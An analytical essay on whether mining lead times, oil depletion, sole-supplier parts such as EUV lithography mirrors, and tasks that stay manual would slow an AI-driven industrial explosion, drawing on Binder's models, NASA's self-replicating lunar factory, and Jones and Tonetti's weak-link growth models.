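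| Iron, gold, silver and other ores | 0.779 | 0.752 | 0.712 | 0.643 |
| Stone, sand and other minerals | 0.781 | 0.759 | 0.725 | 0.662 |
| Coal | 0.783 | 0.769 | 0.747 | 0.706 |
| Oil and gas | 0.730 | 0.582 | 0.410 | 0.233 |
| All mining | 0.695 | 0.498 | 0.320 | 0.166 |

He expects copper and similar metals to need two to three times as much capital over the first several doublings, and iron and other ores about 1.5 times as much, so he concludes that mineral depletion would lower the growth rate by about 0.02 per year. The table supports this estimate, since doubling the capital needed in all three top rows lowers growth by 0.018 in total, which lengthens the doubling time by about eight days.

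The effect is small because mines account for little of the economy's capital. If copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines cost 20 times as much, 1/g (the years of output held as capital) rises only from 1.27 to 1.33, which implies that those mines account for about 0.3% of all capital. Metal and mineral mines together account for 2% to 3%.

To account for poorer ore, Binder raises only the capital that mines need, but poorer ore also takes more energy, explosives and grinding steel. This omission is probably minor. Doubling the energy needed to produce the 5 kg of copper in a humanoid robot would add 185 MJ to the 2,550 MJ needed for the robot's materials, or about 7%. Power systems use more copper, but they can switch to aluminium more easily.

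Davidson and Hadshar don't expect raw materials to limit growth strongly either. They argue that their capital turnover estimate already covers resource costs, because the value that capital produces can include newly mined ore as well as finished machines. But their estimate covers only manufacturing and leaves out the mines that supply it. The argument would hold for an estimate that covered the whole economy.

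Correcting this makes little difference. By Binder's figures, adding metal and mineral mines would lengthen their continuous doubling time of 1.4 years by about two weeks, and adding oil and gas as well would lengthen it by a little over two months in total. Their ratio also reflects today's ore grades. They expect new discoveries and better methods to keep offsetting depletion, as in the past, but several doublings within a few years would leave much less time to find new deposits or improve methods.

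### Oil runs out first

Most of the copper ever mined is still available, but most of the oil ever extracted has been burnt. Binder estimates that the world has burnt 1,572 billion barrels and could recover about 1,500 billion more. He also estimates that a third of the oil used so far, about 500 billion barrels, went into building the capital that exists today. If each further copy of that capital took as much, the remaining oil could build at most three copies, giving an economy four times today's size, even if nobody used oil for anything else.

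Trucks, ships and chemical plants would also need oil during the expansion. Binder estimates that, with these uses included, an economy five times today's size would need a total of 2,500 to 3,500 billion barrels. Oil shale, a rock that yields oil when heated, might add 1,000 to 1,500 billion barrels at very high cost, which would barely be enough.

Binder's one-third share is a rough guess. Investment has averaged about a quarter of world spending, and Binder says the industries behind it use 1.5 to 2 times as much energy per dollar as the average. Multiplying these gives 38% to 50%, which is more than a third. But this calculation treats oil like energy in general, while steelworks and cement kilns mostly burn coal and gas. It also assumes that a growing industrial base would copy today's houses and shops along with its factories. Even if the true share were half or twice Binder's figure,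 the limit would shift by only about one doubling.

If oil ran out, large amounts of natural gas and coal would remain. The world has used about 16% of its recoverable natural gas, and an economy five times today's size would bring that to 48%, close to the share of recoverable oil already used. Coal would last much longer, with more than 10,000 billion tonnes recoverable. Deep coal mines in Appalachia produce about 2.4 tonnes per worker-hour, compared with 29 at surface mines in Wyoming's Powder River Basin, but that gap would matter less if robots did the digging.

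Machines that need liquid fuel could also keep running, because commercial plants already turn coal and gas into synthetic oil. If a tonne of coal yielded two barrels, replacing 2,000 billion barrels of oil would take 1,000 billion tonnes, about a tenth of the recoverable coal. Building enough plants would take a lot of capital, and the process releases more carbon dioxide than burning ordinary oil. Binder considers coal use on that scale catastrophic for the climate, so in practice climate damage would limit fossil fuel use before supply did.

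Growth beyond the first few doublings would therefore need another source of energy, such as solar power. Nuclear power at the costs projected for 2030 would allow growth of at most 0.50 per year, slightly below the 0.58 possible if oil and gas wells needed five times as much capital as they do now.

### How long mines take to open

In *From Discovery to Delay*, a study for S&P Global, Manalo (2026) found that 203 operating mines took an average of 14 years to go from discovery to production. He expects an average of nearly 30 years for another 29 mines that have not opened yet.

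The investment website Crux Investor divides an earlier S&P average of 16.3 years to develop a mine into three parts. Discovery, exploration and studies take 12.3 years, the wait between the final study and the start of construction takes 1.7, and construction takes 2.3. The breakdown does not list permitting time separately, and some of it falls in each of the first two periods. Open-pit mines are slightly quicker to build than underground ones but take longer to get through studies and permits, according to S&P Global.

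S&P Global (2024) puts the average time from discovering a deposit to opening a mine in the United States at almost 29 years, the second longest in the world, but that figure includes projects that have not opened. *From 6 years to 18 years* (Manalo, 2025) gives 19.1 years. Manalo (2026) reports that the time for unopened mines is five times what it was in the 1990s. But that study covers only deposits found since 1990, so any mine in it that opened in the 1990s must have taken less than ten years. Manalo (2024) offers better evidence of a slowdown, with the average rising from 12.7 years for mines that opened in 2005–2009 to 17.9 years for those that opened in 2020–2023.

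Much of this time passes without any physical work. The Bystrinskoye copper mine in Russia opened 32 years after its discovery, partly because its owners struggled to raise money. The Philippine province that contains the Tampakan copper deposit banned open-pit mining for 12 years. In Arizona, the Resolution copper project may not open until the mid-2030s, about 40 years after its discovery, because of opposition from Native American tribes and disputes over permits. Robots would not settle the disputes, though very high returns on investment would make funding easier to find.

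### Whether mining could keep pace

An economy can grow fast even if its mines take a long time to build. If mines take three years to build and the economy doubles every year, builders can start eight times as much mining capacity in each three-year cycle as in the one before. Starting early ties up capital, but mines need so little capital that this slows growth only slightly. At a growth rate of 0.6 per year, a construction time of 2.3 years roughly doubles the effective cost of a mine's capital, which would lower the growth rate by about another 0.02 per year.

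This answer works only once growth is steady. Suppose mines produce 100 units of ore today and industry needs 200 next year, 400 the year after and 800 in the third year. Builders can start 700 units of new capacity now to meet the third year's demand, but they cannot supply the missing ore in the first two years. A shortage of copper can stop a motor factory even if copper mines account for only 0.3% of the economy's capital, so the small effect of ore costs on growth does not answer the objection that mines open too slowly.

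The copper shortage would come mainly from expanding the rest of the industrial base, rather than from building the robots. Twenty million humanoids with 5 kg of copper each would use 100,000 tonnes, about 0.4% of a year's output. But for the 800 million tonnes of copper now in use to grow at 0.6 per year, mines would have to produce 480 million tonnes a year, 21 times as much as today. Even if the industrial base needed to duplicate only a quarter of that copper, because much of the rest is in homes and consumer goods, mines would have to produce five times as much as today.

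Recent mining booms have been slower than this would require. According to US Geological Survey figures, world lithium output and Indonesian nickel output each roughly tripled between 2020 and 2024, a growth rate of about 0.27 per year. At that rate, copper mining would take six years to grow fivefold and 11 years to grow 21-fold. Mines with robot crews and unlimited funding could probably expand faster, but lithium and nickel are favourable cases because each boom could draw machinery and skilled workers from the rest of the industry. That would be impossible if every kind of mine expanded at once.

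Existing mines could fill only part of the gap. According to Binder's figures, American mines run at 85% of capacity, so full use would add about 18% to output. Large mines already run day and night with several crews, so running longer would probably add less than Binder assumes. He bases his assumption on miners' average workweek of 46 hours, but that figure measures each worker's hours rather than the mine's.

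The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* may therefore be too optimistic about the early years. It applies the same delay to every industry, at most half a year in its realistic range, and finds that output of primary metals could double in months. By the half-time rule, a mine that takes 2.3 years to build has a delay of more than a year, not counting any wait for permits.

Exploration would be less of a problem at first, because known copper deposits could supply an economy 3.6 times today's size. If governments quickly approved mines at these deposits, the first large ones could open two to three years after full automation. Electricity generation would take about four years to double in Binder's model, so part of the mining delay would overlap with that wait. If approvals took as long as they do now, mining could easily become the slowest part of the expansion.

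## Specialised parts and the length of supply chains

A robot needs bearings, a bearing factory needs grinding machines, and grinding machines need bearings and chips. Industry depends on thousands of these products, and some come from only one or two firms. If an essential product can't double as fast as everything else, growth eventually falls to the rate at which that product can expand. Cutting-edge chips are the most likely example. They could hold back growth in the early years, but they probably wouldn't slow an economy that was already growing steadily.

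### Thousands of products in 398 industries

Binder's model has 398 industries and treats each one's output as a single product, while the customs codes for world trade distinguish more than 5,000 groups of goods. If firms could double 99% of an industry's products but not the remaining 1%, the model would show almost no shortage, even if every factory needed that 1%.

Some categories are finer than this objection suggests. The American tables have one category for ball and roller bearings and another for semiconductor machinery. But the most advanced chip-making machines are made in the Netherlands, so the second category covers the production of other equipment.

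NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982), the proceedings of a 1980 summer study edited by Robert Freitas and William Gilbreath, gives a condition for a supply chain to be finite. Suppose a machine contains 1,000 kinds of part, and the equipment needed to make each kind adds an average of r new kinds to the list. Those new kinds also need equipment, which adds more kinds at the same rate. The list is finite only if r is less than 1. It then totals 1,000/(1 − r) kinds, which is 2,000 for r = 0.5 and 100,000 for r = 0.99.

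The world's industry already makes all its own machines from a finite number of parts, so its supply chains are finite. It remains uncertain how fast every stage of those chains can expand at once.

### The suppliers behind one machine

Lithography machines use light to print circuit patterns on chips. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes machines that use it. ASML delivered 48 EUV machines in 2025, according to the newsletter writer Winston. ASML's *2025 Annual Report* reports 5,100 suppliers, but these support all its products and probably include sellers of ordinary supplies.

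An EUV machine has roughly 100,000 parts, according to the market research firm TrendForce, and the latest model costs more than $350 million. The machine makes its light by using a laser to turn droplets of tin into plasma. The German company TRUMPF (2025) says its new laser for these machines weighs over 20 tonnes and has more than 450,000 parts. A laser can't have more parts than the machine it belongs to, so the two firms must count differently. One might count a circuit board as a single part while the other counts every component on it.

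Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machine has to guide it with mirrors in a vacuum. The German optics company Zeiss makes the mirror system, which weighs 3.5 tonnes and has over 35,000 parts. The light reflects about 11 times before it reaches the chip, and each mirror reflects at most 70% of the light that hits it. At most about 2% (0.7¹¹) of the light therefore reaches the chip, which is why the laser has to be so powerful.

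Further back, the supply chain reaches ordinary raw materials. The mirrors' reflective coating consists of alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon. Much of the world's molybdenum comes from copper mines, and silicon comes from quartz. The quantities in 48 machines are tiny compared with what mines already produce. The difficult steps are shaping, coating and measuring the mirrors. The equipment for those steps contains chips, so existing chips help make the machines that print new ones.

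Winston notes that the hardest parts each have only one qualified supplier. This is partly because the market is so small. A second mirror maker would have to spend heavily to share the orders for 48 machines a year, but it might make a profit if customers wanted 500. Zeiss could also build more plants. Having a sole supplier is therefore not a permanent physical limit, although a new plant would take time to build and a competitor would have to learn or rediscover what Zeiss knows.

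### Closure

Closure is the share of an industrial base's parts and materials that it can make itself. A base with 99% closure by mass has to import 1 kg for every 100 kg it adds.

Suppose such a base starts at 1,000 tonnes and doubles ten times, reaching 1,024,000 tonnes. It imports 1% of the 1,023,000 tonnes it adds, or 10,230 tonnes, which is about ten times its starting mass. About half of those imports arrive during the last doubling.

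| Closure by mass | Imports over 10 doublings (multiples of starting mass) | Imports over 20 doublings (multiples of starting mass) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 102 | 105,000 |
| 96% | 41 | 42,000 |
| 99% | 10 | 10,500 |
| 99.9% | 1 | 1,050 |

High closure makes imports small at first, but they still have to grow as fast as the base. Suppose the 1,000-tonne base needs 1 kg of imports for every 100 kg it adds, and could double every year with enough imports. It would need about 7 tonnes of imports a year at first. If suppliers could provide 100 tonnes a year and increase that at a rate of 0.1 per year, they would meet the base's needs for 4.5 years. After that, the supply of imports would limit growth. The base's growth rate would halve within two years of the shortage starting, fall to about 0.2 per year after five, and eventually approach 0.1 per year.

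Raising closure to 99.9% would cut imports tenfold but delay the shortage by less than four years, from 4.5 years to 8.4, because the base grows so much faster than its suppliers.

The world imports nothing, but the same arithmetic applies to any product whose makers expand more slowly than everyone else. If every new factory needed a fixed number of advanced chips, the supply of those chips would play the same role as imports in the example.

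Measuring closure by mass can also make an industrial base look more independent than it is. A base that could make every part of a 60 kg robot except its 60 grams of chips would have 99.9% closure for that robot.

### NASA's self-replicating lunar factory

The 1980 NASA study described a factory that would land on the Moon as a 100-tonne "seed" and build another 100 tonnes of its own machinery each year. Robots would dig up lunar soil, a chemical plant would extract metals and other materials, and machines would cast and assemble the parts. The seed would cover a disc 120 metres across and draw 1.7 megawatts from a roof of solar cells.

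The study assumed the one-year replication time, so it is not independent evidence that industry could double in a year. The team chose the figure for reasons similar to those behind the 100-tonne mass, such as agreement with earlier studies, and then checked whether rough estimates for the machines were consistent with it. Those estimates totalled between 63 and 146 tonnes, with power needs of 0.47 to 11.5 megawatts. The study's growth table counts two calendar years for each working year, presumably because the factory would stop during the two-week lunar night.

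Its power budget looks generous, at least for simple parts. A working year at 1.7 megawatts would provide about 540 megajoules per kilogram of new factory, roughly ten times the electricity needed to smelt a kilogram of aluminium.

Earlier studies found that space factories could reach 90–96% closure when making other products. The remaining 4–10%, which engineers called "vitamin parts", might include microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments. These are light enough to send from Earth at first, but at 96% closure, ten doublings of a 100-tonne seed would require about 4,100 tonnes of them.

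According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004), the NASA team aimed for 100% closure of materials and parts, including chips. *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity* (2016) puts the design's closure at 80%, which conflicts with that aim.

For materials, the team calculated how much lunar soil a factory would have to process to obtain every chemical element in its machines.

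| What the factory has to make | Chemical elements | Soil per kg of product, for full closure |
|---|---|---|
| The materials that American industry uses | 84 | 2,984 kg |
| A simpler average of American material use | 28 | 1,631 kg |
| The lunar factory's own machines | 18 | 45 kg |

In all three cases, 2 to 14 kg of soil per kilogram of product would be enough for more than 90% closure. Most of the digging would go towards the last few percent, so the study suggests that importing 5–10% may be more economical. Designing machines around common elements also helps a great deal (bottom row). *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) likewise argues that closure favours common minerals and simple designs, though it relies on material from asteroids to reach full closure on the Moon.

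The evidence for parts is weaker. *LMF Parts Fabrication Sector*, an appendix to the study, estimates that the seed would contain about a million parts of perhaps a thousand kinds. Proving that the factory could make them all would have required a complete list, which the appendix estimates would take tens of thousands of hours to compile. It argues instead that casting, vapour deposition, extrusion and laser machining could make the common types, such as bolts, shafts and springs. Plaster moulds are accurate to about 0.1 mm for small parts, but precision bearings need an accuracy of a few thousandths of a millimetre, so lasers would have to provide the extra accuracy.

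The appendix puts the mass of the chip-making plant at 7 tonnes, about a third of the weight of a single laser in today's most advanced lithography machines. Chips were far simpler in 1980, and closure would be much easier for a base that could use chips of that kind, but robots that need modern AI could not run on them.

### Later lunar designs and a printer that prints its own parts

Later researchers tried to avoid landing a complete factory on the Moon. *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016) starts with 7.7 tonnes of equipment that can't copy itself. This equipment makes cruder, heavier machines from lunar soil, and later generations gradually become more sophisticated. The share of electronics made on the Moon rises from 90% in the third generation to 100% in the sixth.

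Electronics make up about 390 kg of the first 7.7 tonnes, or 5%. If the Moon never made its own chips, the mass of chips launched from Earth would grow exponentially, and launching them would become too expensive within a few decades, so the plan has robots build lithography machines on the Moon. Under the plan, landing a total of 12 tonnes would produce 156 tonnes of equipment, and landing 41 tonnes would produce as much as 40,000 tonnes.

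These totals come from a simple spreadsheet and depend heavily on manufacturing speed. In the model, each 3D printer makes 0.5 kg of parts an hour, while commercial machines of the time made 0.10 to 0.15 kg. At the commercial speed, each generation could take ten years to build the next, rather than two. Metzger and colleagues suggest casting most parts in moulds instead, which would be faster.

Designs that import more can double sooner. Workshops held between 1978 and 1980 considered partly self-replicating lunar factories of 15 to 107 tonnes that would double every 90 days, according to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*. Any such doubling time should be given with the factory's closure, or how much of itself it can make, because the figure excludes the time needed to make imported parts, which may be the most difficult ones.

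RepRap, an open-source 3D printer that makes many of its own plastic parts, is an example of partial closure. According to the project's website, the printed share is 70%, and the project plans for later versions to print circuits, though not chips. In *Towards a Self-Manufacturing Rapid Prototyping Machine*, Sells describes assembling a working copy from printed parts, and the copy then printed one of its own parts. He left fasteners out of his count of the copy's parts, so the printed share depends partly on which parts are counted.

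Jones, Haufe and colleagues estimated in *RepRap* (2011) that there were about 4,500 RepRap 3D printers after two and a half years. Starting from a single machine, that would be 12 doublings of two and a half months each. But self-copying can't have been essential to their spread, since factories could make the same machines. According to Hackaday's *Getting It Right by Getting It Wrong* (2016), hardly any owners printed other printers by 2016, and mass-produced versions cost less. There is little benefit in a machine being able to make its own parts when specialised factories can supply them cheaply.

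### What happens when a part goes missing

The earthquake and tsunami that struck Japan in March 2011 cut off many factories from their suppliers. Boehm, Flaaen and Pandalai-Nayar (2019) studied American subsidiaries of Japanese companies in *Input Linkages and the Transmission of Shocks*. The subsidiaries' output fell roughly one for one with their imports in the months after the earthquake, which suggests that they could hardly replace the missing parts.

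The effect on the whole economy was much smaller. In *Supply Chain Disruptions*, Carvalho, Nirei and colleagues (2021) traced the damage through Japan's networks of suppliers and customers. They estimated that the disaster lowered the country's economic growth by 0.47 percentage points the following year.

The chip shortage of 2021 lasted longer. In September, the consulting firm AlixPartners estimated that carmakers would make 7.7 million fewer vehicles that year because of the shortage and lose $210 billion in revenue. That is about $27,000 per vehicle, although many of the missing chips cost only a few dollars. Carmakers found some ways around the shortage. General Motors sold some cars without heated seats, for example, and Tesla rewrote software so that it could use different chips.

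Some inputs are much easier to do without than others. A steelworks can't run without iron, but it can run for months without management consultants. For *Forecasting the propagation of pandemic shocks with a dynamic input-output model* (2022), Pichler, Pangallo and colleagues asked industry analysts which inputs were critical to each industry. Their model forecast that British output would fall by 21.5% in the second quarter of 2020, close to the official figure of 22.1%. Models that treated every input as essential overestimated the fall.

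Binder's model makes the same assumption, which overstates the harm from losing minor inputs. Its broad categories can also hide shortages of critical inputs, which leads it to understate the harm. The pandemic results do not show which error is larger over several years of rapid growth.

Sudden shortages are also an imperfect guide to planned growth. Firms had no warning of the earthquake, while a growing industrial base could order parts and build plants in advance. But a firm that loses a supplier can often turn to another with spare capacity, and there would be little spare capacity if every industry were expanding at once.

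### The dispute over chips

After Binder published the first part of his series, a reader suggested that advanced chips might be the main obstacle to doubling capital every year. Binder replied that chip production is a small part of the capital an economy needs, even if computing is expensive, and that building more capacity can make up for long lead times. The reader answered that this depends on whether more money can rapidly expand such a complex industry, and that chips might become the limit at the fourth doubling rather than the first.

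Binder's answer works for steady growth. Suppose chip plants make up 1% of all capital and take three years to start producing, while everything else starts at once. In his model at emergency utilisation, the lag equation gives a growth rate of 0.73 per year instead of 0.79, which raises the doubling time from 10.6 months to 11.4. If chip plants make up 3% of capital, the doubling time is 12.5 months.

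As with mines, though, builders would have to start chip plants years ahead, and nobody will have done so when full automation begins. If about 300 EUV machines are in use, doubling that number in a year would take about 300 new ones, more than six times the 48 that ASML sold in 2025. Yearly sales had risen only 14% from 42 in 2021, although sales depend on customers' orders as well as on how many machines ASML can make.

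An economy could get through part of this period by diverting chips from other uses. If robots, factories and the data centres that run them used a fifth of advanced chips at the start, taking the rest from phones and other consumer goods would give them five times as many chips, enough for 2.3 doublings.

Another reader pointed out that firms might struggle to expand EUV production quickly but could still make many more older-generation chips, which have larger features. Motor controllers and most sensors don't need the latest chips, though AI computing benefits from them. Nvidia's A100, an AI chip from 2020 that TSMC made without EUV, is about a third as fast as the H100 chips in Binder's model. If AI workers needed three times as many chips at the same price, his doubling time would rise by only about half a month, because data centres account for 2–3% of capital in the model.

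Making more of the older, simpler chips would still require many more of the older lithography machines, and ASML also makes most of the more advanced of these. The 2021 chip shortage mainly involved older chips, so manufacturers may not be able to increase supply quickly even though these chips are simpler.

Stockpiles would help for a shorter time. If demand doubled every year while production stayed the same, a stockpile equal to one year's production would last about 17 months. A stockpile ten times as large, which nobody is likely to have, would last only 3.4 years.

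Together, these measures could plausibly support two to four doublings while new chip plants and lithography factories were being built. The reader's guess of a limit around the fourth doubling is reasonable if the chip industry expands slowly. Binder's conclusion holds if the industry's suppliers can eventually double every year. Nobody has published a detailed estimate of how fast those suppliers could expand. Such an estimate would best start with the EUV mirrors, because Zeiss is their only supplier and every additional machine needs a set.

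## Production steps that stay manual

Binder's growth rates assume that machines can do every task. If people still had to do one task in 20, output could grow 20-fold before labour ran short, as long as any worker could switch to that task. If only a few specialists could do it, and they already worked full time, output could not grow until other people or machines could do it too.

### Amdahl's law

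In 1967, the computer engineer Gene Amdahl pointed out that adding processors to a computer speeds up only the parts of a program that the processors can share. The rest takes as long as before, so the program always takes at least that long.

The same holds for a construction project. Suppose a factory takes 12 months to build, and one of those months is wiring that electricians do at human pace. If machines do the other 11 months of work ten times as fast, the project takes 1 + 11/10 = 2.1 months. At 100 times the speed, it takes about 1.1 months, and even with faster machines it can't take less than the one month needed for wiring.

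In general, if h is the share of the original time that stays at human pace and machines do the rest s times as fast, then

overall speed-up = 1/(h + (1 − h)/s).

Here h is 1/12 and s is 10, so the project goes 5.7 times as fast. The formula assumes that no other work happens during the human step. If the electricians can wire one hall while machines build the next, part of their month adds no time to the project.

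The human month acts as a lag, and like other delays it matters much more when growth is fast. Suppose it comes at the end of every project, after the builder has committed all the materials, and there are no other delays. By the lag equation, an economy that would otherwise grow at 0.8 per year then grows at 0.75, and its doubling time rises by about three weeks. One that would otherwise grow at 8 per year grows at 5.2, and its doubling time rises from about one month to seven weeks.

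### One task in 20

In his August 2026 essay, Binder makes a similar argument about quantity. If people must still do one task in 20, the workers who used to do the other 19 can move to it. That task then has 20 times as many workers, so output can be 20 times as large. That is 4.3 doublings, or a little over four years if output doubles every year. Binder expects that by then people will probably have found a way to automate the last tasks too.

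The calculation works only if "one task in 20" means a twentieth of all working hours. If the remaining task takes up a tenth of the hours, output can grow only tenfold.

It also assumes that everyone can do the remaining work. The room for growth is the number of people able to do the task divided by the number it needs today. The table shows this for an economy of 1,000 workers in which 50 people do the task that machines can't.

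| Who can do the remaining task | Possible growth in output | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 workers | 20-fold | 4.3 |
| The 50 specialists and 450 others | 10-fold | 3.3 |
| The 50 specialists and 50 others | 2-fold | 1 |
| Only the 50 specialists, who are already fully occupied | none | 0 |

Even specialists usually spend some of their time on tasks that don't need their skills. If an electrician spends half the day driving, fetching parts and filling in forms, machines could take over those tasks, and the industrial base could double once without more electricians.

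If an electrician's apprenticeship takes four years, an economy that would otherwise double every year would need 16 times as many electricians by the time its first new apprentices qualified. AI systems that instruct workers step by step, as in Davidson and Hadshar's first stage, could shorten the training considerably for work that needs ordinary dexterity. They would help less with work that depends on manual skill, such as fine welding.

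On the other hand, workers could come from outside industry. If a fifth of all workers had industrial jobs and machines took over nearly everyone else's work as well, industry would have room to grow 100-fold. This is an upper limit, because many people would probably still want human teachers and nurses.

Binder's expectation about the last tasks is harder to check. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives self-driving cars as an example of slow automation, because more than 20 years have passed since a famous 2005 race for driverless vehicles. Four years would be very short by that standard. But in Binder's scenario, AI can already do the other 95% of the work, including engineering, so engineers would have much better tools for the remaining 5% than they had in 2005.

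If the last tasks stayed manual, labour would limit growth after the fourth doubling. For the industrial base to keep doubling every year after that, the human hours needed per unit of output would have to halve every year.

### Tasks as weak links

Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019) studied this problem for the whole economy in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, and argued that growth may depend less on what we do well than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". As machines make some goods cheap, spending shifts towards the tasks that remain slow and expensive, so further progress with machines adds less and less to total output.

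By 2023 there were many objections of this kind, but few included numbers. In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu reviewed nine arguments against growth of 30% a year or more, including regulation, production bottlenecks and a preference for goods made by people. They judged none decisive. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even, but warned against high confidence in that figure.

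Jones and Tonetti have since quantified the bottleneck argument. In their model, production requires many tasks, and firms use either people or machines for each one, whichever is cheaper. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. At σ = 0 it can't do so at all, just as extra car bodies can't make up for missing engines. At any value below 1, including the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use, every task is essential, and if one is limited, total output stays finite even with unlimited output from all the others.

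If machines could do unlimited amounts of tasks that now account for a share s of all costs, and nothing else changed, total output would rise by a factor of

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)).

Software is about 2% of the American economy. With σ at 0.5, unlimited free software would raise output by only about 2%, and with σ at 0.3 by even less. Jones and Tonetti also apply the formula to all cognitive work, which they assume makes up a third of the economy. With σ at 0.3, making that work free and unlimited would raise output by less than a fifth, so by this estimate AI limited to cognitive work would not start an industrial explosion.

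However, "nothing else changed" means that people whose tasks are automated do not take up other work. Binder assumes that they do, which makes a large difference. Suppose equal numbers of people do each of 20 equally important tasks, and machines then do unlimited amounts of 19 of them. The table shows the level output could reach, as a multiple of its original level.

| σ | If workers stay where they are | If all workers move to the last task |
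|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 20 |
| 0.3 | 3.6 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 400 |

Binder's 20-fold growth is the top figure in the right-hand column, so even the strictest weak links do not refute his argument by themselves. The result depends much more on whether workers can move. With σ at 0, the same economy could grow 20-fold or not at all, depending on whether they can.

### What automation has contributed so far

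Jones and Tonetti also used their model to estimate how much American growth since 1950 came from automation. They looked at total factor productivity, the part of output growth that doesn't come from additional capital and labour. It grew by 1.2% a year in the private business sector between 1950 and 2023.

No statistics record what share of tasks machines did in each decade. One set of estimates comes from ChatGPT, which listed the essential tasks in each industry and estimated how far firms had automated each one at various dates. By these estimates, machines did a third of the tasks in American business in 1950 and 81% in 2023, with firms automating a little under 2% of the remaining tasks each year.

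Jones and Tonetti then calculated what would have happened if firms had stopped handing new tasks to machines in 1950, while machines kept improving at the tasks they already did. At least 87% of the productivity growth would not have happened. Productivity would have risen by about 12% over the 73 years instead of growing 2.4-fold.

The loss is so large because the tasks machines already did would have made up a shrinking share of total costs as those tasks became cheaper. Computers show the same pattern. Their share of American business income fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3% recently, even though computing power increased enormously.

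The 87% is a rough estimate that depends heavily on σ. It falls to 57% if σ is 0.1 and rises to 134% if σ is 0.5, which would mean that productivity shrank. An earlier version of the results in *Past Automation and Future AI* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) used σ = 0.5, so its main result was 134%. In that version, halving ChatGPT's estimate of the automation rate cut the loss to 45%. Jones and Tonetti call their use of ChatGPT a "heroic measurement" and plan to repeat it many times to check its consistency.

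The main finding still seems believable, and it fits Binder's view quite well. If past growth came mostly from giving machines new tasks, giving them all the remaining tasks within a few years should have a very large effect.

### Why the forecasts differ so much

Jones and Tonetti nevertheless project slow growth if automation continues at its historical pace. American growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would be with constant growth. If machines everywhere instead improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. In his slides from May 2026, Jones gives a slightly faster version of this second projection, in which growth reaches 13% in 2040.

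An infinite income is impossible. This result shows that the model has no limits on land, energy or materials, and that its growth speeds up without end once the human share of the work becomes small enough.

Most of the difference from Binder comes from the starting assumption. Binder asks what would happen once machines can do everything, while Jones and Tonetti model how the economy might gradually get there. If no task in their model needs people any longer, output depends only on capital, as it does in Binder's. But in the slow projection that is far off, and whether machines eventually take over all tasks or leave 3% to people makes almost no difference to growth over the next 75 years.

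The pace of automation is another reason Jones and Tonetti would be sceptical of Binder's answer about the last tasks. At the historical rate of about 2% a year, halving the number of tasks left to people takes 35 years, but if output doubled every year, human work per unit would have to halve every year.

Another difference is which parts of the economy count. Jones and Tonetti cover all private business, including shops, where machines do only about half the tasks. They list some jobs that may stay human for decades:

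- looking after a confused patient with dementia at night
- rewiring a renovated building
- running a kindergarten class
- negotiating a delicate business deal
- playing professional sport

A self-expanding industrial base could do without most of these. Binder argues that whether AI can replace doctors, lawyers or babysitters is "irrelevant" to how fast such an economy can grow, because the economy needs construction, machining and assembly. This is a good answer to the examples about care and sport, but not to wiring, which every new factory needs.

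The forecasts also assume very different levels of investment. In Jones and Tonetti's model, the economy always invests 20% of its output in new capital. Capital starts out worth 2.5 years of output, and 5% of it wears out each year. If machines took over all work tomorrow and these numbers stayed the same, the economy would grow 3% per year (0.20/2.5 − 0.05) until the machines improved. If it reinvested all its output, it would grow 35% per year (1/2.5 − 0.05) and output would double in about two years.

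This weakens a criticism in Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a blog post written after a talk by Jones. The post attributes roughly all of the disagreement to when robots will be able to do general work as well as a typical person. It puts this around 2030 and predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. The post is right that σ stops mattering for labour once no task needs people. But even robots this capable would not produce 30% growth at first if the economy still consumed four-fifths of its output. The 2030 date is also a guess, since it partly assumes that AI's progress on computer tasks will carry over to physical ones.

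Other economists disagree about whether the last bottleneck will ever go away. According to *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), Restrepo (2025) models an economy in which machines eventually take over every task that growth depends on. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* itself argues that the lasting bottleneck is the cost of having people check the machines' work.

### Factories where robots build robots

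Some factories already come close to making robots with robots. The best known belong to FANUC, a Japanese maker of industrial robots and machine-tool controls. Thousands of robots build new robots at its headquarters, according to the trade-press article *FANUC completes production of 1 millionth robot*. FANUC says the site also has factories for motors, amplifiers and controls, and for machining, die casting and painting.

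FANUC's *Annual Report 2021* (2021) dates the company's first unmanned night-time machining to 1980. Machining is well suited to unmanned operation because a machine tool can cut metal for hours once a person or another machine has loaded it.

Assembly took longer to automate, but robots now do much of it too. FANUC's *Introduction of Factories* describes a motor plant where fetching parts, assembly, testing and packaging are highly automated. In the company's control factories, robots do complex assembly that only people could do before.

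Checking the finished parts is harder to automate. FANUC's *Tsukuba Machining Factory* describes a large robot that holds each part while a small one removes the rough edges, so people no longer have to clamp the part. Machines also feed parts into the measuring equipment. But more than four decades after its first unmanned night shifts, FANUC still lists visual inspection and screw inspection as difficult to automate.

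Car plants are also only partly automated. Machines have replaced the most labour in pressing, welding and painting, which involve heavy parts or harmful fumes, according to *From automation to autonomy and collaboration*, an article by the Japanese electronic component maker Murata. People still work alongside robots in inspection and in final assembly, where a car's roughly 30,000 parts come together.

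Cables are especially hard for robots to handle because they bend and don't lie in exactly the same place each time. DirectIndustry (2026), a trade magazine, calls the assembly of cable harnesses "notoriously tricky" and reports that FANUC has been demonstrating a robotic system for it. Demonstrating such a system is still some way from running it all day on a production line without help.

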